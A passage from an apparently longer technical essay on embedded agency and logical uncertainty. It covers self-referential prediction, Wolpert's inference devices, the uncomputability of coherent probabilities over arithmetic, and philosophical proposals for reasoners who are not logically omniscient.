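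This argument limits how much detail an agent can store, but the agent could still know the laws of its world, which may be short. *Embedded Agency* allows that a small agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. To simulate the world step by step in full detail, Emmy would need to store the state of the whole world, including herself.

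The limit affects a Bayesian agent as soon as it chooses its hypotheses. If Emmy cannot store any candidate world in full, the true one is not on her list, and more data may not help. Suppose the radioactive box prints 1 with chance 0.5, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each 0 divides them by 1.5. Since 1s and 0s are equally likely, the odds drift up and down forever, and the agent is sometimes almost certain of 0.6 and sometimes almost certain of 0.4. *Embedded Agency* includes such endless oscillation among the failures that can occur when the truth is missing from the hypotheses. The agent's probability that the next bit is 1 stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so in this case its predictions are less wrong than its beliefs about the source.

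### A device that contradicts the agent

An agent that is part of the world faces a different difficulty when the world responds to its predictions. *Embedded Agency* describes a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of an unfinished road, while builders who have seen the map build the road to prove it wrong. The sealed box can do the same if it simply reads the agent's prediction of the next bit and prints the opposite. No prediction can then be correct, because a correct one would be a bit b equal to 1 − b, and no such bit exists.

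The agent can know everything about how this box works. The box contains no hidden seed and nothing random, and the agent can do the one subtraction required. It knows that the box will print 0 if it enters 1. It still cannot enter a correct answer, because the entry itself causes the outcome. The program D in the proof about halting relies on the same reversal, but this box does not need unlimited memory or time.

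A bystander who sees the agent's entry can predict the bit correctly every time, as long as the box does not read the bystander's forecast. The agent's private prediction is also correct, because after entering a 1 it expects a 0. To make that private prediction wrong too, the box would have to read the agent's memory, which is possible in principle if the agent is an ordinary physical object. The agent could also leave the slot empty and predict what the box does in that case, but then it would not have answered the question.

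### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves a general theorem of this kind about anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls. Let U be a set of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time and including the agent. An inference device is a pair of functions of the history:

- X, the setup, gives the state in which the agent prepares the device, including the question it considers.
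- Y, the conclusion, gives the answer, yes or no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

The subject of the question is a third function, Γ, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ of Γ, some setup guarantees a right answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, there is a value x such that in every history with X = x, Y is yes exactly when Γ = γ. Put in terms of the weather, Wolpert's smallest example has three histories:

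| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 gives the right answer to "Is it clear?" in both a and c. Setup 2 occurs only in b, where "no" is the right answer to "Is it cloudy?" The device therefore infers the state of the sky.

Wolpert proved that for every device there is some function it does not infer. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup that guarantees a right answer to "Is your answer no?" In any history with that setup, Y would be yes exactly when Y is no, which is impossible. The box with the slot makes this visible, because the bit it prints is always the reverse of the answer.

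A second device may be able to predict the first. But Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If two such devices, Alice and Bob, could infer each other, both would answer correctly if we asked Alice "Is Bob's answer yes?" and Bob "Is Alice's answer no?" But Alice is right only if their answers match, and Bob is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. Putting an overseer in charge of a team of devices doesn't help, because the team and the overseer together count as one device, which cannot infer its own conclusion.

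These proofs assume almost nothing about physics. They hold in a finite, deterministic universe without chaos, so the objection that the universe is finite does not apply to them, though it weakens the argument from Gödel's theorem. They would hold even if the devices could compute things that no Turing machine can, or send signals faster than light. They also hold when a device gives its answer after the event it concerns.

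The proofs depend heavily on the question asked. They show that the device cannot infer its own answer, or anything that always matches or reverses it, but they don't rule out inferring the state of the sky at noon. Wolpert also proves that if the histories can be listed as first, second, third and so on, then for any function with at least three values there is a device that infers it. This is weak reassurance, since the device in his proof answers "no" in every history except one. It meets his definition of inference because, for nearly every value, it has a setup in which "no" happens to be right. Wolpert acknowledges that the definition counts answers that are right by accident. This low standard makes the impossibility theorem stronger, because a device that fails it would fail any stricter one.

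Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, on one reading, because even a clockwork universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicts its future. This conclusion applies to an intellect that lives in the universe and gives answers there. Laplace's description does not require his intellect to do either, and the theorem does not affect an intellect that watches from outside, as Alexei does, and keeps silent.

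### Knowledge as the ability to answer

Wolpert also uses inference devices to define a kind of knowledge that escapes logical omniscience. He complains that the possible-worlds account allows one to say that a rock on the moon "knows" whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature is compatible with only some worlds. A rock cannot answer questions, and on Wolpert's definition knowledge requires answers. A device knows that Γ has the value γ, over some set W of histories, if it meets three conditions:

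1. It infers Γ, using setups that guarantee right answers in every history in which they occur, including those outside W.
2. Within W, it answers yes when the question is whether Γ equals γ.
3. Within W, it answers no when the question is about any other value.

His example is a thermometer that indicates whether the temperature is ten degrees Celsius. It gives a "yes" at ten degrees and would have given a "no" at any other temperature, so it knows that the temperature is ten degrees. It follows that the temperature is above freezing, but to know that, the thermometer would need a setup that also correctly indicates at other temperatures whether it is above freezing. It gives the same "no" at five degrees and at minus five, and it may have no other setup that distinguishes them. So the thermometer can know one fact without knowing another that follows from it.

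Wolpert and Aaronson both make knowledge depend on a range of questions that the agent could answer. Aaronson's questions form an infinite family of problems, to be answered within a time limit. Wolpert's cover the different ways the world might have been, regardless of how long an answer takes, so his account does not separate easy consequences from hard ones. The thermometer fails to know that it is above freezing, even though this follows easily from "ten degrees". A device can even know "A and B" without knowing A. Wolpert admits that a person who reads the thermometer can work out that it is above freezing, and that his definition does not match the ordinary meaning of "know". He designed it for facts about the physical world, so it doesn't explain how someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing a theorem.

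### Announcing a probability instead

Wolpert also assigns probabilities to the histories, so that a device need only be right most of the time, though its answers are still yes or no. He scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, takes the expected score under the best setup for each question, and averages over the questions. A perfect device has accuracy 1, and one that answers by tossing a coin has accuracy 0. In one of his examples, two devices infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1, because the questions that would produce a contradiction rarely occur together. But if each device has two equally likely setups, independent of the other's, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. A device's accuracy about its own answer remains 0, because it is always right about "Is your answer yes?" and always wrong about "Is your answer no?"

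An agent might do better by entering a probability in the slot instead of a bit. Let p be the probability it announces for a 1, and let g(p) be the chance that the box prints a 1 after reading p. The forecast is accurate if g(p) = p. If the box prints a 1 with chance 1 − p, the agent can forecast accurately by entering 0.5. If the chance is 1 − p², it can enter about 0.618. Whenever g is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = p somewhere between 0 and 1, so an accurate forecast exists.

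An agent cannot accurately forecast a box that applies a sharp threshold to its forecast. The agent enters p, its probability that the next bit will be 1, and the box prints 0 if p is 0.5 or more and 1 if p is less. Every forecast is wrong because an entry of 0.5 or more makes a 1 impossible and a lower entry makes it certain. If the agent cautiously enters 0.5 every time, it keeps forecasting a 50% chance of a 1 while the box prints only 0s. The agent never gives the bit that appears a probability above one half, so it does no better than someone guessing a fair coin, although a bystander who sees the entries can predict every bit.

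In a real box, electrical noise would blur the threshold, so the chance of a 1 would fall steeply but smoothly as p rises past 0.5. Some forecast in the blurred region would then be accurate, but the agent can use it only if the slot accepts a precise enough number. If the slot takes two decimal places, the builder can fit the whole blur between 0.49 and 0.50, so that no possible entry is accurate.

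If the box must fix its bit before the agent's fair coin lands, an agent that enters the result of the toss is right half the time, whatever the box does. If the box reads the slot after the toss, the coin makes no difference. Randomizing also helps in rock-paper-scissors, where a player whose opponent can predict each move will keep losing. *Embedded Agency* gives the standard remedy, which is to play each move with probability 1/3.

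## Why fully coherent probabilities cannot be computed

An agent that cannot prove or disprove a sentence of arithmetic can still give it a probability. An assignment of probabilities to all sentences is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms, gives every theorem of PA probability 1, and gives every sentence that PA refutes probability 0. Undecided sentences can have probabilities in between. Many coherent probabilities exist, but no program can compute one, even with unlimited time and memory.

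### A weighting of complete theories

A theory is complete if it contains, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. PA is not complete, but there are many ways to extend it to a complete and consistent theory, because either an undecided sentence or its negation can be added without contradiction. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) reports Haim Gaifman's 1964 proof that every coherent probability amounts to a weighting of these complete theories. The weights add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. Theorems of PA have probability 1 because all the theories contain them.

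PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then PA is consistent. A complete theory can therefore contain both "PA is consistent" and "ZFC is consistent", only "PA is consistent", or neither. All three kinds of theory exist if ZFC is in fact consistent. If an agent gives them total weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, its probability is 0.97 that PA is consistent and 0.90 that ZFC is consistent.

Theories of the last kind contain the false sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1", but for each particular number they also contain the true sentence that this number does not encode such a proof. They are still consistent, because a proof can mention only finitely many of these numbers. A coherent agent may therefore give weight to theories that are wrong about the natural numbers.

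### Drawing a theory at random

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposes a way to choose the weights. He builds a theory from random sentences:

1. A random grammar generates a sentence symbol by symbol, so that short sentences are more likely than long ones.
2. If the sentence contradicts those kept so far, the process discards it. Otherwise the process keeps it.
3. The process repeats these steps forever.

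The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. The process can start with no axioms or with a chosen set, such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA).

This probability is coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent collection, so the process keeps it as soon as the grammar generates it, which happens eventually with probability 1. The collection can't contain both a sentence and its negation, and it can't rule out both, so it ends up with exactly one of them, and their probabilities add up to 1. Every sentence consistent with the starting axioms has a positive probability, since the grammar might generate it first.

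No program can carry out the second step, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore gives an approximation. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, a program builds one random collection of sentences after another. In round t, it spends time t looking for a contradiction after adding each sentence, and removes the sentence if it finds one. The round ends when A or its negation appears. As t grows, the search misses fewer contradictions, and the share of rounds that end with A approaches the probability of A. But one can never tell from the program's output how close the current share is to that probability.

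The weights also cause a flaw in statistical reasoning, which Paul Christiano noticed and Hahn described in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* after a workshop in December 2013. Suppose an agent has 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated statements and learns that exactly 90% of them are true. It should presumably give each one a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin to decide whether each statement it meets is true, until it has met about a fifth of them. By then about half of that fifth are false, which accounts for all the false statements, so the rest must be true. If the process met the statements in a random order, each would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But it tends to meet statements with short descriptions early, so those get a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.9.

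Demski and others later replaced the random sentences with the output of random programs. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version still learns from data less well than Solomonoff's prior, though its proof has an acknowledged gap.

### Following a branch of positive probability

No choice of weights would make the probabilities computable. Suppose a program could compute a coherent probability P, meaning that, given any sentence and any required accuracy, it would halt with an approximation that accurate. An agent could then use the program to build a complete theory.

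The agent lists all sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and chooses, for each one, either the sentence or its negation. Let C be the conjunction of everything chosen so far, with P(C) > 0, and let φ be the next sentence on the list. Coherence requires that

P(C) = P(C and φ) + P(C and not φ),

so at least one of the two probabilities on the right is positive. The agent computes both with increasing accuracy until one of them is clearly above zero. For example, an estimate of 0.03 with an error of at most 0.01 is enough. This search always ends. The agent adds φ or its negation accordingly and moves on to the next sentence.

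The choices form an endless branch, and the sentences on it make up a theory with these properties:

- It is complete, because the agent makes a choice for every sentence.
- It contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the agent never chooses it.
- It is consistent. A contradiction would involve only finitely many of the chosen sentences, and PA would refute their conjunction. That conjunction would then have probability 0, but the agent made sure that it was positive.
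- A program can list it.

By Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem, no theory has all four properties, so no program computes P. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses this argument, which depends on the incompleteness of PA. For Presburger arithmetic, which is complete and decidable, a program can compute a coherent probability by giving every theorem 1 and every other sentence 0.

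The fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA does not by itself show that a coherent P cannot be computed. Theorems have probability 1, but an agent with a program for P could not reliably recognise them by checking for probability 1, for two reasons. First, the program supplies only approximations. An estimate of 1 with an error of at most a millionth is compatible with both 1 and 0.9999995, and greater accuracy leaves the same doubt. Second, a coherent P can give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems, as happens when all the probability is on a single complete theory. The branch argument avoids both problems because it only has to confirm that some probability is above zero, which a finite approximation can do.

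Mercier and colleagues repeat the shortcut informally in their conclusion, writing that any probability function that gives all theorems probability 1 must have some means of recognising theorems. A probability function that puts all its weight on a single complete theory is a counterexample. It gives probability 1 to every theorem but also to every undecided sentence in that theory, so an agent cannot tell from its values which sentences are theorems. The formal proof by Mercier and colleagues does not rely on their informal remark.

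### Learning a general rule

Coherence alone does not make an agent learn sensibly. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) lists other properties one might want. The probabilities should fit what the agent already knows, agree with ordinary deduction when the agent is certain of its premises, and allow Bayesian updating. They should also let the agent become confident of general claims by observing instances. As it sees more and more ravens, all of them black, its probability that all ravens are black should approach 1.

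A natural prior fails this last test. Suppose the agent treats the colour of each raven as an independent toss of a fair coin. After seeing a million black ravens, it still gives probability 1/2 to the next one being black. It also gives probability 0 to "all ravens are black", however many black ravens it sees.

Suppose instead that the agent gives probability 0.1 to "all ravens are black" and 0.9 to the coin-toss hypothesis. After n black ravens, Bayes' theorem gives

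P(all are black | the first n are black) = P(all are black) / P(the first n are black).

For n = 10 this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1024), or about 0.991, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The limit is 1 because the general claim starts with a positive probability, 0.1, and P(the first n are black) falls towards that same value.

The Gaifman condition guarantees the latter for every general claim. For a property ψ of natural numbers, the condition requires that

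P(some number has ψ) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 has ψ or 1 has ψ or … or n has ψ).

The probability of an existential claim must equal the limit of the probabilities of its finite disjunctions. This condition assigns probability zero to theories in which every numbered raven is black but some raven is not. If such a theory had probability 0.1 and "all ravens are black" also had probability 0.1, no number of black ravens could raise the probability that all ravens are black above 1/2, because every observation would fit both equally well.

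Hutter and colleagues prove that a probability can confirm every suitable general claim exactly when it satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives each of those claims a positive probability. A claim is suitable if it has a model in which the language has enough names to distinguish any two different functions it can describe. To show that such a probability exists, they list all sentences with a model of this kind, choose one such model for each, and give the i-th model weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. No program can produce this list, and the paper leaves practical approximations as an open problem.

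The condition can also conflict with open-mindedness. Suppose a language's only name for a raven is "Alf". The sentence "Alf is black and some raven is not" is consistent, but the condition forces its probability to 0 because the only instance the language can express is "Alf is black and Alf is not".

### Why the condition leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic

In arithmetic, where every natural number has a name, the Gaifman condition makes the agent certain of the right answer to every halting question, including the one about the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory. The sentence "M halts" means that there is a number n such that machine M has halted within n steps. If M never halts, PA proves for each n that M does not halt within n steps, so every finite disjunction of the statements "M has halted within n steps" has probability 0. By the Gaifman condition,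 the probability of "M halts" is the limit of these probabilities, which is 0, so "M never halts" has probability 1. If M does halt, PA proves it, so "M halts" has probability 1.

The probabilities of more complicated sentences follow in the same way. Suppose the sealed box runs a known program. The negation of "the box prints infinitely many 1s" is "there is some second n after which the box prints only 0s". For any particular n, the claim that only 0s follow is equivalent to the claim that a machine looking for a later 1 never halts, so it already has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim is true for some n, the negation has probability 1. If it is false for every n, all finite disjunctions of these claims have probability 0, and so does the negation. Each further "for every" or "there is" adds another step of the same kind.

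Mercier and colleagues prove this for all of arithmetic. If a probability function gives theorems of PA the value 1, is additive for sentences that PA proves incompatible, and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. (Their statement of the theorem has a product where the additivity rule needs a sum.) The Gaifman condition therefore rules out the original plan of giving undecided sentences probabilities between 0 and 1.

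Such a probability P is not even arithmetically definable, unlike many uncomputable functions. A function is arithmetically definable if a formula in the language of arithmetic specifies its values, or approximations to them. The formula can use "for every number" and "there is a number" as often as needed, so it can define things that no program can decide, such as which programs halt. If a formula defined approximations to P, then "for every k, the k-th approximation is within 2⁻ᵏ of 1" would express that a sentence has probability exactly 1, although a program cannot confirm this. The sentences with probability 1 are the true ones, so this would define the set of true sentences of arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

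Even a weaker demand on learning leads to false beliefs. In a 2014 MIRI report, Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied computable probabilities that converge to 1 on every true sentence of the form "for every x, …", where a program can check each instance, such as "this machine never halts". They proved that, under some plausible coherence assumptions, the limiting probabilities of some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", such as "the box prints infinitely many 1s", must be arbitrarily low. An agent that learns all truths of the first form from their instances would therefore end up almost certain that some true sentences of the second form are false.

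### Putnam's two requirements

The philosopher Hilary Putnam encountered this conflict in inductive logic, which is meant to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Rudolf Carnap had defined degrees of confirmation only for very simple languages, and Putnam's *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956) responds to the complaint that science needs richer ones. Mercier and colleagues take two requirements from Putnam's work: the language must be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities must be accessible, since Putnam thought of an inductive logic as a design for a learning machine. They interpret the first as requiring that the language include arithmetic, and the second as requiring that the probabilities ideally be computable.

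Gaifman and Marc Snir made the best-known attempt at such a system in 1982. They added a few empirical predicates to arithmetic, such as "the box prints a 1 at second n". In every possible world of their framework, the numbers are the ordinary natural numbers and arithmetic is the same. Only the empirical facts vary. Their probabilities obey three axioms:

1. A sentence that is true in all these worlds has probability 1.
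2. If two sentences are never true together, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.
3. The Gaifman condition holds.

Arithmetic is the same in every world, so the first axiom gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. Tarski's theorem therefore implies that no probability satisfying the axioms is arithmetically definable.

Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed calling a probability definable if a formula specifies its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 5 is 0", because these determine all its other values. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences use no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, which removes the reason for having a rich language. The proposal seems adequate for an agent that only bets on particular bits. If the agent treats the bits as fair coin tosses, it can easily compute the probability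 of any finite printout. But to compute the probability of "the first bit is 1 and Goldbach's conjecture is true", it would have to settle the conjecture, because the probability is 1/2 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false.

Dropping only the Gaifman condition would not help, since the first axiom already gives arithmetical truths probability 1. Mercier and colleagues also claim that the first two axioms imply the Gaifman condition when all worlds contain the same countable list of named objects. Their proof assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive cases, while the second axiom covers only finitely many. Without this assumption, an agent could satisfy the first two axioms but violate the Gaifman condition by being certain that the box will print exactly one 1 while giving probability 0 to the 1 appearing at any particular second. The result about definability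 does not need the assumption.

### Probabilities that a program can only approach

Mercier and colleagues then replace truth in all worlds with provability. Theorems of PA, with the empirical predicates added to its language, have probability 1, and probabilities add for sentences that PA proves incompatible. These weaker axioms again define a coherent probability, which a program can approach but not compute.

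To construct one, we go through all sentences in order and add each sentence unless PA together with the earlier choices refutes it, in which case we add its negation. A program cannot decide whether a refutation exists, but it can add each sentence provisionally. If it later finds a refutation, it switches to the negation and redoes the later choices. The first choice changes at most once. After it has settled, the second changes at most once more, and so on. Every choice therefore becomes final eventually, though the program cannot determine when. The result is a limit-computable complete theory, and giving its sentences probability 1 and all others 0 yields a coherent probability.

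An agent with only these extreme probabilities cannot learn by updating. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several complete theories from different empirical assumptions and mix them. For example, they could give half the weight to a theory that assumes "the first bit is 1" and half to one that assumes "the first bit is 0". Observing the bit then eliminates one theory, so updating is possible. However, a finite mixture is a poor prior because each theory predicts every bit with certainty. If the box prints bits that contradict all the theories, the evidence has probability 0 and Bayes' theorem cannot be applied. Demski's prior, started from PA, is also limit-computable and avoids this problem because it gives every finite printout a positive probability.

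Coherence also rules out an option between computable and limit-computable, a program that keeps raising a reliable lower bound toward each probability. If the negation of φ has probability at least 0.55, then φ has probability at most 0.45, so lower bounds on the negation give upper bounds on φ. By running the program on both, the agent could enclose the probability of φ as tightly as it liked, and so compute it. A program that keeps lowering an upper bound would lead to the same result. Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit-computable probabilities are the best that these axioms allow.

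They find this unsatisfying because, at any finite stage, the current value may be far from the limit, and the agent does not know whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve as the sample grows. Here no computable rule can give the speed of convergence in general, because such a rule would make the probability computable.

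Mercier and colleagues go further and call a probability that can only be computed in the limit as useless for finite beings as one that is not arithmetically definable. That seems too strong, because an agent can use the intermediate values if there is some independent reason to trust them. Convergence to a coherent limit is not such a reason. *Inductive Coherence* points out that a program's probabilities can converge in this way even if it never gives reasonable probabilities to claims about calculations that are too demanding to run. Logical inductors have coherent limiting probabilities, according to *Logical Induction* (2016), and they also have guarantees about their intermediate values.

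Mercier and colleagues suggest asking for less than coherence. One option is to spread probability over "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that need not be consistent. Another is to drop the demand that the agent know every theorem and require only that

P(B | A, A → B) = 1,

so that an agent that has learned A and has learned that A implies B can conclude B. They leave the details open, and much depends on what the agent is certain of at the start. First-order logic has versions in which this step, from A and A → B to B, is the only rule of inference. If the agent gives probability 1 to all the axioms of such a system and to those of PA, and otherwise follows the usual rules of probability, then each step of a proof passes certainty on to the next and every theorem gets probability 1 after all. The weaker requirement can therefore help only if the agent starts out less than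 certain of some axioms or breaks another rule of probability.

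## Relaxing the demand that a reasoner know all logic

Philosophers have proposed weaker demands than full coherence since the 1960s, mainly because it seems unfair to call people irrational for not having finished a calculation. To compare these proposals, let D be the sentence "the 1,000th decimal digit of π is 2 or more". That digit is a 9, so D is a theorem of arithmetic, and a coherent agent gives it probability 1. An agent that has not calculated the digit, and knows only that eight of the ten possible digits would make D true, will probably give it 0.8. A second agent, which has not calculated the digit either, gives probability 0.99 to its being a 7 and bets accordingly. A theory of limited reasoning should allow the first agent's 0.8 and fault the second agent's 0.99 on grounds that don't require knowing the digit.

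### Two arguments for certainty

The Dutch book argument for coherence comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The first agent gives D a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2, so it values at 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 0 or 1, and will buy it for 19 cents. The ticket cannot win, so the agent loses 19 cents in every logically possible world.

James Joyce's 1998 argument uses accuracy instead of money. Suppose the penalty for a probability is the square of its distance from the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The first agent's total penalty for D and its negation is then (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. With probabilities of 1 and 0, the penalty would be 0. Since D is true in every logically possible world, 1 and 0 are more accurate than 0.8 and 0.2 in all of them. According to this argument, that makes it irrational to hold the agent's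 probabilities.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, explains that both arguments rule out any option that some alternative beats in every world in a given set. Mathematicians have proved that probabilities pass both tests exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values (1 or 0) that the sentences have in those worlds. If the set contains only logically possible worlds, every such average gives D the value 1. If it also contains worlds in which the digit is 0 or 1, and these have a total weight of 0.2, D gets 0.8 and neither argument rules that out. So the case for logical omniscience depends on which worlds belong in the set.

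### A better-informed bookmaker

To sell the losing ticket deliberately, a bookmaker must know that the digit is neither 0 nor 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent doesn't know. People with better information often win bets, and a bettor who loses to someone who has seen that the favourite is lame has not been irrational. The accuracy argument has a similar weakness. Dogramaci points out that nobody doubted that certainty about every logical truth would be accurate. The dispute is over whether a person without a proof is irrational to lack that certainty.

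This reply does not excuse every incoherence. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.8 to both D and its negation. A bookmaker who knows nothing about π can sell it a ticket on each for 79 cents, pay out a dollar on the one that wins, and keep 58 cents. The agent could have avoided this loss without any arithmetic, by knowing that a sentence and its negation are never both true.

Many Bayesians answer that the full demand applies to an ideally rational agent. David Christensen gives the example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a wild grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but is not confident that she is in danger. She is plainly irrational, and Christensen argues that someone who made no mistakes of this kind would be logically omniscient. He compares this ideal to perfect play in chess, which even Garry Kasparov falls short of.

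Dogramaci distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". It can mean a simplification, as when a physicist ignores friction, but the convenience of a simplification is no reason to accept its absurd results. It can also mean a person who never breaks a rule of rationality, and Dogramaci sees no rule that requires people to calculate faster or produce every proof. Kelly goes wrong because she ought to care whether she is in danger, and the conclusion is one simple step away. Following Gilbert Harman, Dogramaci adds that people should not clutter their minds with consequences that don't interest them. Believers can often leave a question alone, unlike chess players, who must move on every turn.

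That last contrast is less convincing for an agent that has to accept or refuse a ticket on D by noon, since it does have to act. But if the agent has no time to calculate, a wrong answer seems to be a mistake about π rather than a failure of rationality.

### Probabilities that change with thinking

The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) with the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. The bettor could comply fully with the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a case with higher stakes. John Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before a bomb explodes, and the answer is on a note within reach. If Watson is already certain of every logical truth, he gains nothing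 by looking at the note and wastes a little effort, so under standard decision theory he should not look.

I. J. Good, another statistician, gave up the assumption that only new evidence can change a probability, and allowed an agent's probabilities to change as it thinks. The first agent can then have a probability of 0.8 now and 1 once it has calculated the digit, and it makes sense for Watson to look at the note.

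The requirements on the second agent are weak, however. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to a 7 and 0.1 to each of the other nine digits, it can quickly see that the ten probabilities add up to 1.89 and that it has to revise some of them. But if it divides the remaining 0.01 among the other nine digits, it will find no conflict until it calculates the digit.

### Worlds the agent has not ruled out

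In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage by replacing logical possibility with what he called personal possibility. Roughly, something is personally possible for an agent if the agent doesn't yet know that it is false. The agent is then no longer guaranteed to respect logical relations it hasn't noticed. For the first agent, each of the ten digits is still personally possible, so 0.8 is acceptable.

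Pettigrew extends the idea and defends it by asking which worlds we may fairly use to judge an agent's choice. He calls a choice irrational if some alternative is better in every world that the agent's own observation and reasoning have left open. Judging by the actual world alone would make every unlucky bet irrational, and judging by only the logically possible worlds could make an agent irrational for a reason it had no way of seeing yet.

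He explains how this works with three sentences, which could be A, "the digit is 0", B, "the digit is 1", and C, "the digit is 0 or 1". An agent that has not yet looked at how the sentences are built faces eight combinations of true and false, and it may assign any probabilities, even 0.1 to A and 0.05 to C. Once it notices that C means "A or B", four combinations remain, and the probability of C must be at least as high as the larger of the probabilities of A and B, and no higher than their sum. Once it also notices that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain, and the probability of C must equal the sum of theirs.

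Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that Hacking's definition does not require an agent to notice even the most trivial logical step. Hacking suggested that a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent could still punish careless reasoning. Eells replied that such a bookmaker cannot exploit an incoherence that neither has noticed, so an agent would count as rational as long as it did not notice its mistakes.

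Dogramaci has a similar worry about theories that rely on what might be true for a person. If a student accepts every line of a proof but doubts the conclusion, one can always say that the conclusion might still be false for this student, and then no one ever breaks the theory's rule. Pettigrew answers that some people clearly have ruled things out. He has derived one law of logic many times, so he ought to be certain of it, and he would break the rule if a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it. This example shows that an agent can break the rule, but not how much an agent ought to rule out.

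Dogramaci's own proposal is slightly more demanding. An agent should become certain of a sentence if it is considering that sentence, or ought to be, and is in a position to know that the sentence is true. An agent is in a position to know what follows by a simple step, but not a remote theorem for which it has no proof. This rule covers Kelly's case and permits the first agent's probability of 0.8. The second agent knows that exactly one of ten digits is correct, so Dogramaci's rules require its ten probabilities to add up to 1, which is possible even if it assigns 0.99 to the 7.

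### Mercury's orbit and old evidence

Scientists sometimes gain confidence in a theory by working out what it implies. Astronomers had long known that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implies the extra shift, and they took his result as strong support for the theory. Bayes' theorem seems to rule this out. If the evidence E is already certain, then P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) = P(H) for every hypothesis H, so E cannot support any of them.

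Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), proposed that what scientists learned was not E but the fact that H entails E. He added "H entails E" to the agent's language as a single unanalysed sentence, L, which can have any probability between 0 and 1. With E certain, an agent might start with these probabilities:

| | L true | L false |
|---|---|---|
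| H true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

H has probability 0.3 before the discovery. When the agent learns L, only the first column remains, and the probability of H rises to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Pettigrew explains that the extra sentence is necessary because, without it, one would have to represent the discovery as ruling out "H is true and E is false", which an agent certain of E already gives probability 0.

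The increase depends on the numbers in the table. If H and L were both true with probability 0.05, and the rest of the first column were 0.35, learning L would lower the probability of H to 0.125. Garber's method shows how a logical discovery can support a theory, but explaining why this one should have done so requires further assumptions. The philosopher Colin Howson argues that Garber-style approaches cannot solve the problem and that ordinary Bayesian theory already can. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that later versions, which replace entailment with looser kinds of explanation, are unsound or under-motivated.

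Garber's agent still needs Boolean omniscience, which Eells thought too demanding because even a small language contains enormously complicated tautologies. The agent need not be certain of D, because it can treat D as another unanalysed sentence. Garber therefore permits the first agent's 0.8, but also the second agent's 0.99.

Haim Gaifman, who had characterised coherent probabilities in 1964, proposed a weaker requirement in 2004 for agents with limited resources. An agent's probabilities need to be coherent only within the restricted set of sentences it is reasoning about, and it no longer needs a single assignment to all sentences. If that set contains just the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" and their combinations, the agent can coherently give D a probability of 0.8, or instead give "the digit is 7" a probability of 0.99. If the set grows to include every line of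 a calculation of the digit, and the agent is certain of each link between the lines, D must have probability 1.

### No stable middle way

A natural compromise is to require an agent to respect the obvious consequences of its beliefs and excuse it from the rest. Elga and Rayo show that this fails. As with knowledge, a chain of easy steps can end in a conclusion that is far from obvious. Let each of the sentences A₁, A₂, … record everything worked out so far in a calculation of the digit, and let the last be D. An agent that respects every step has

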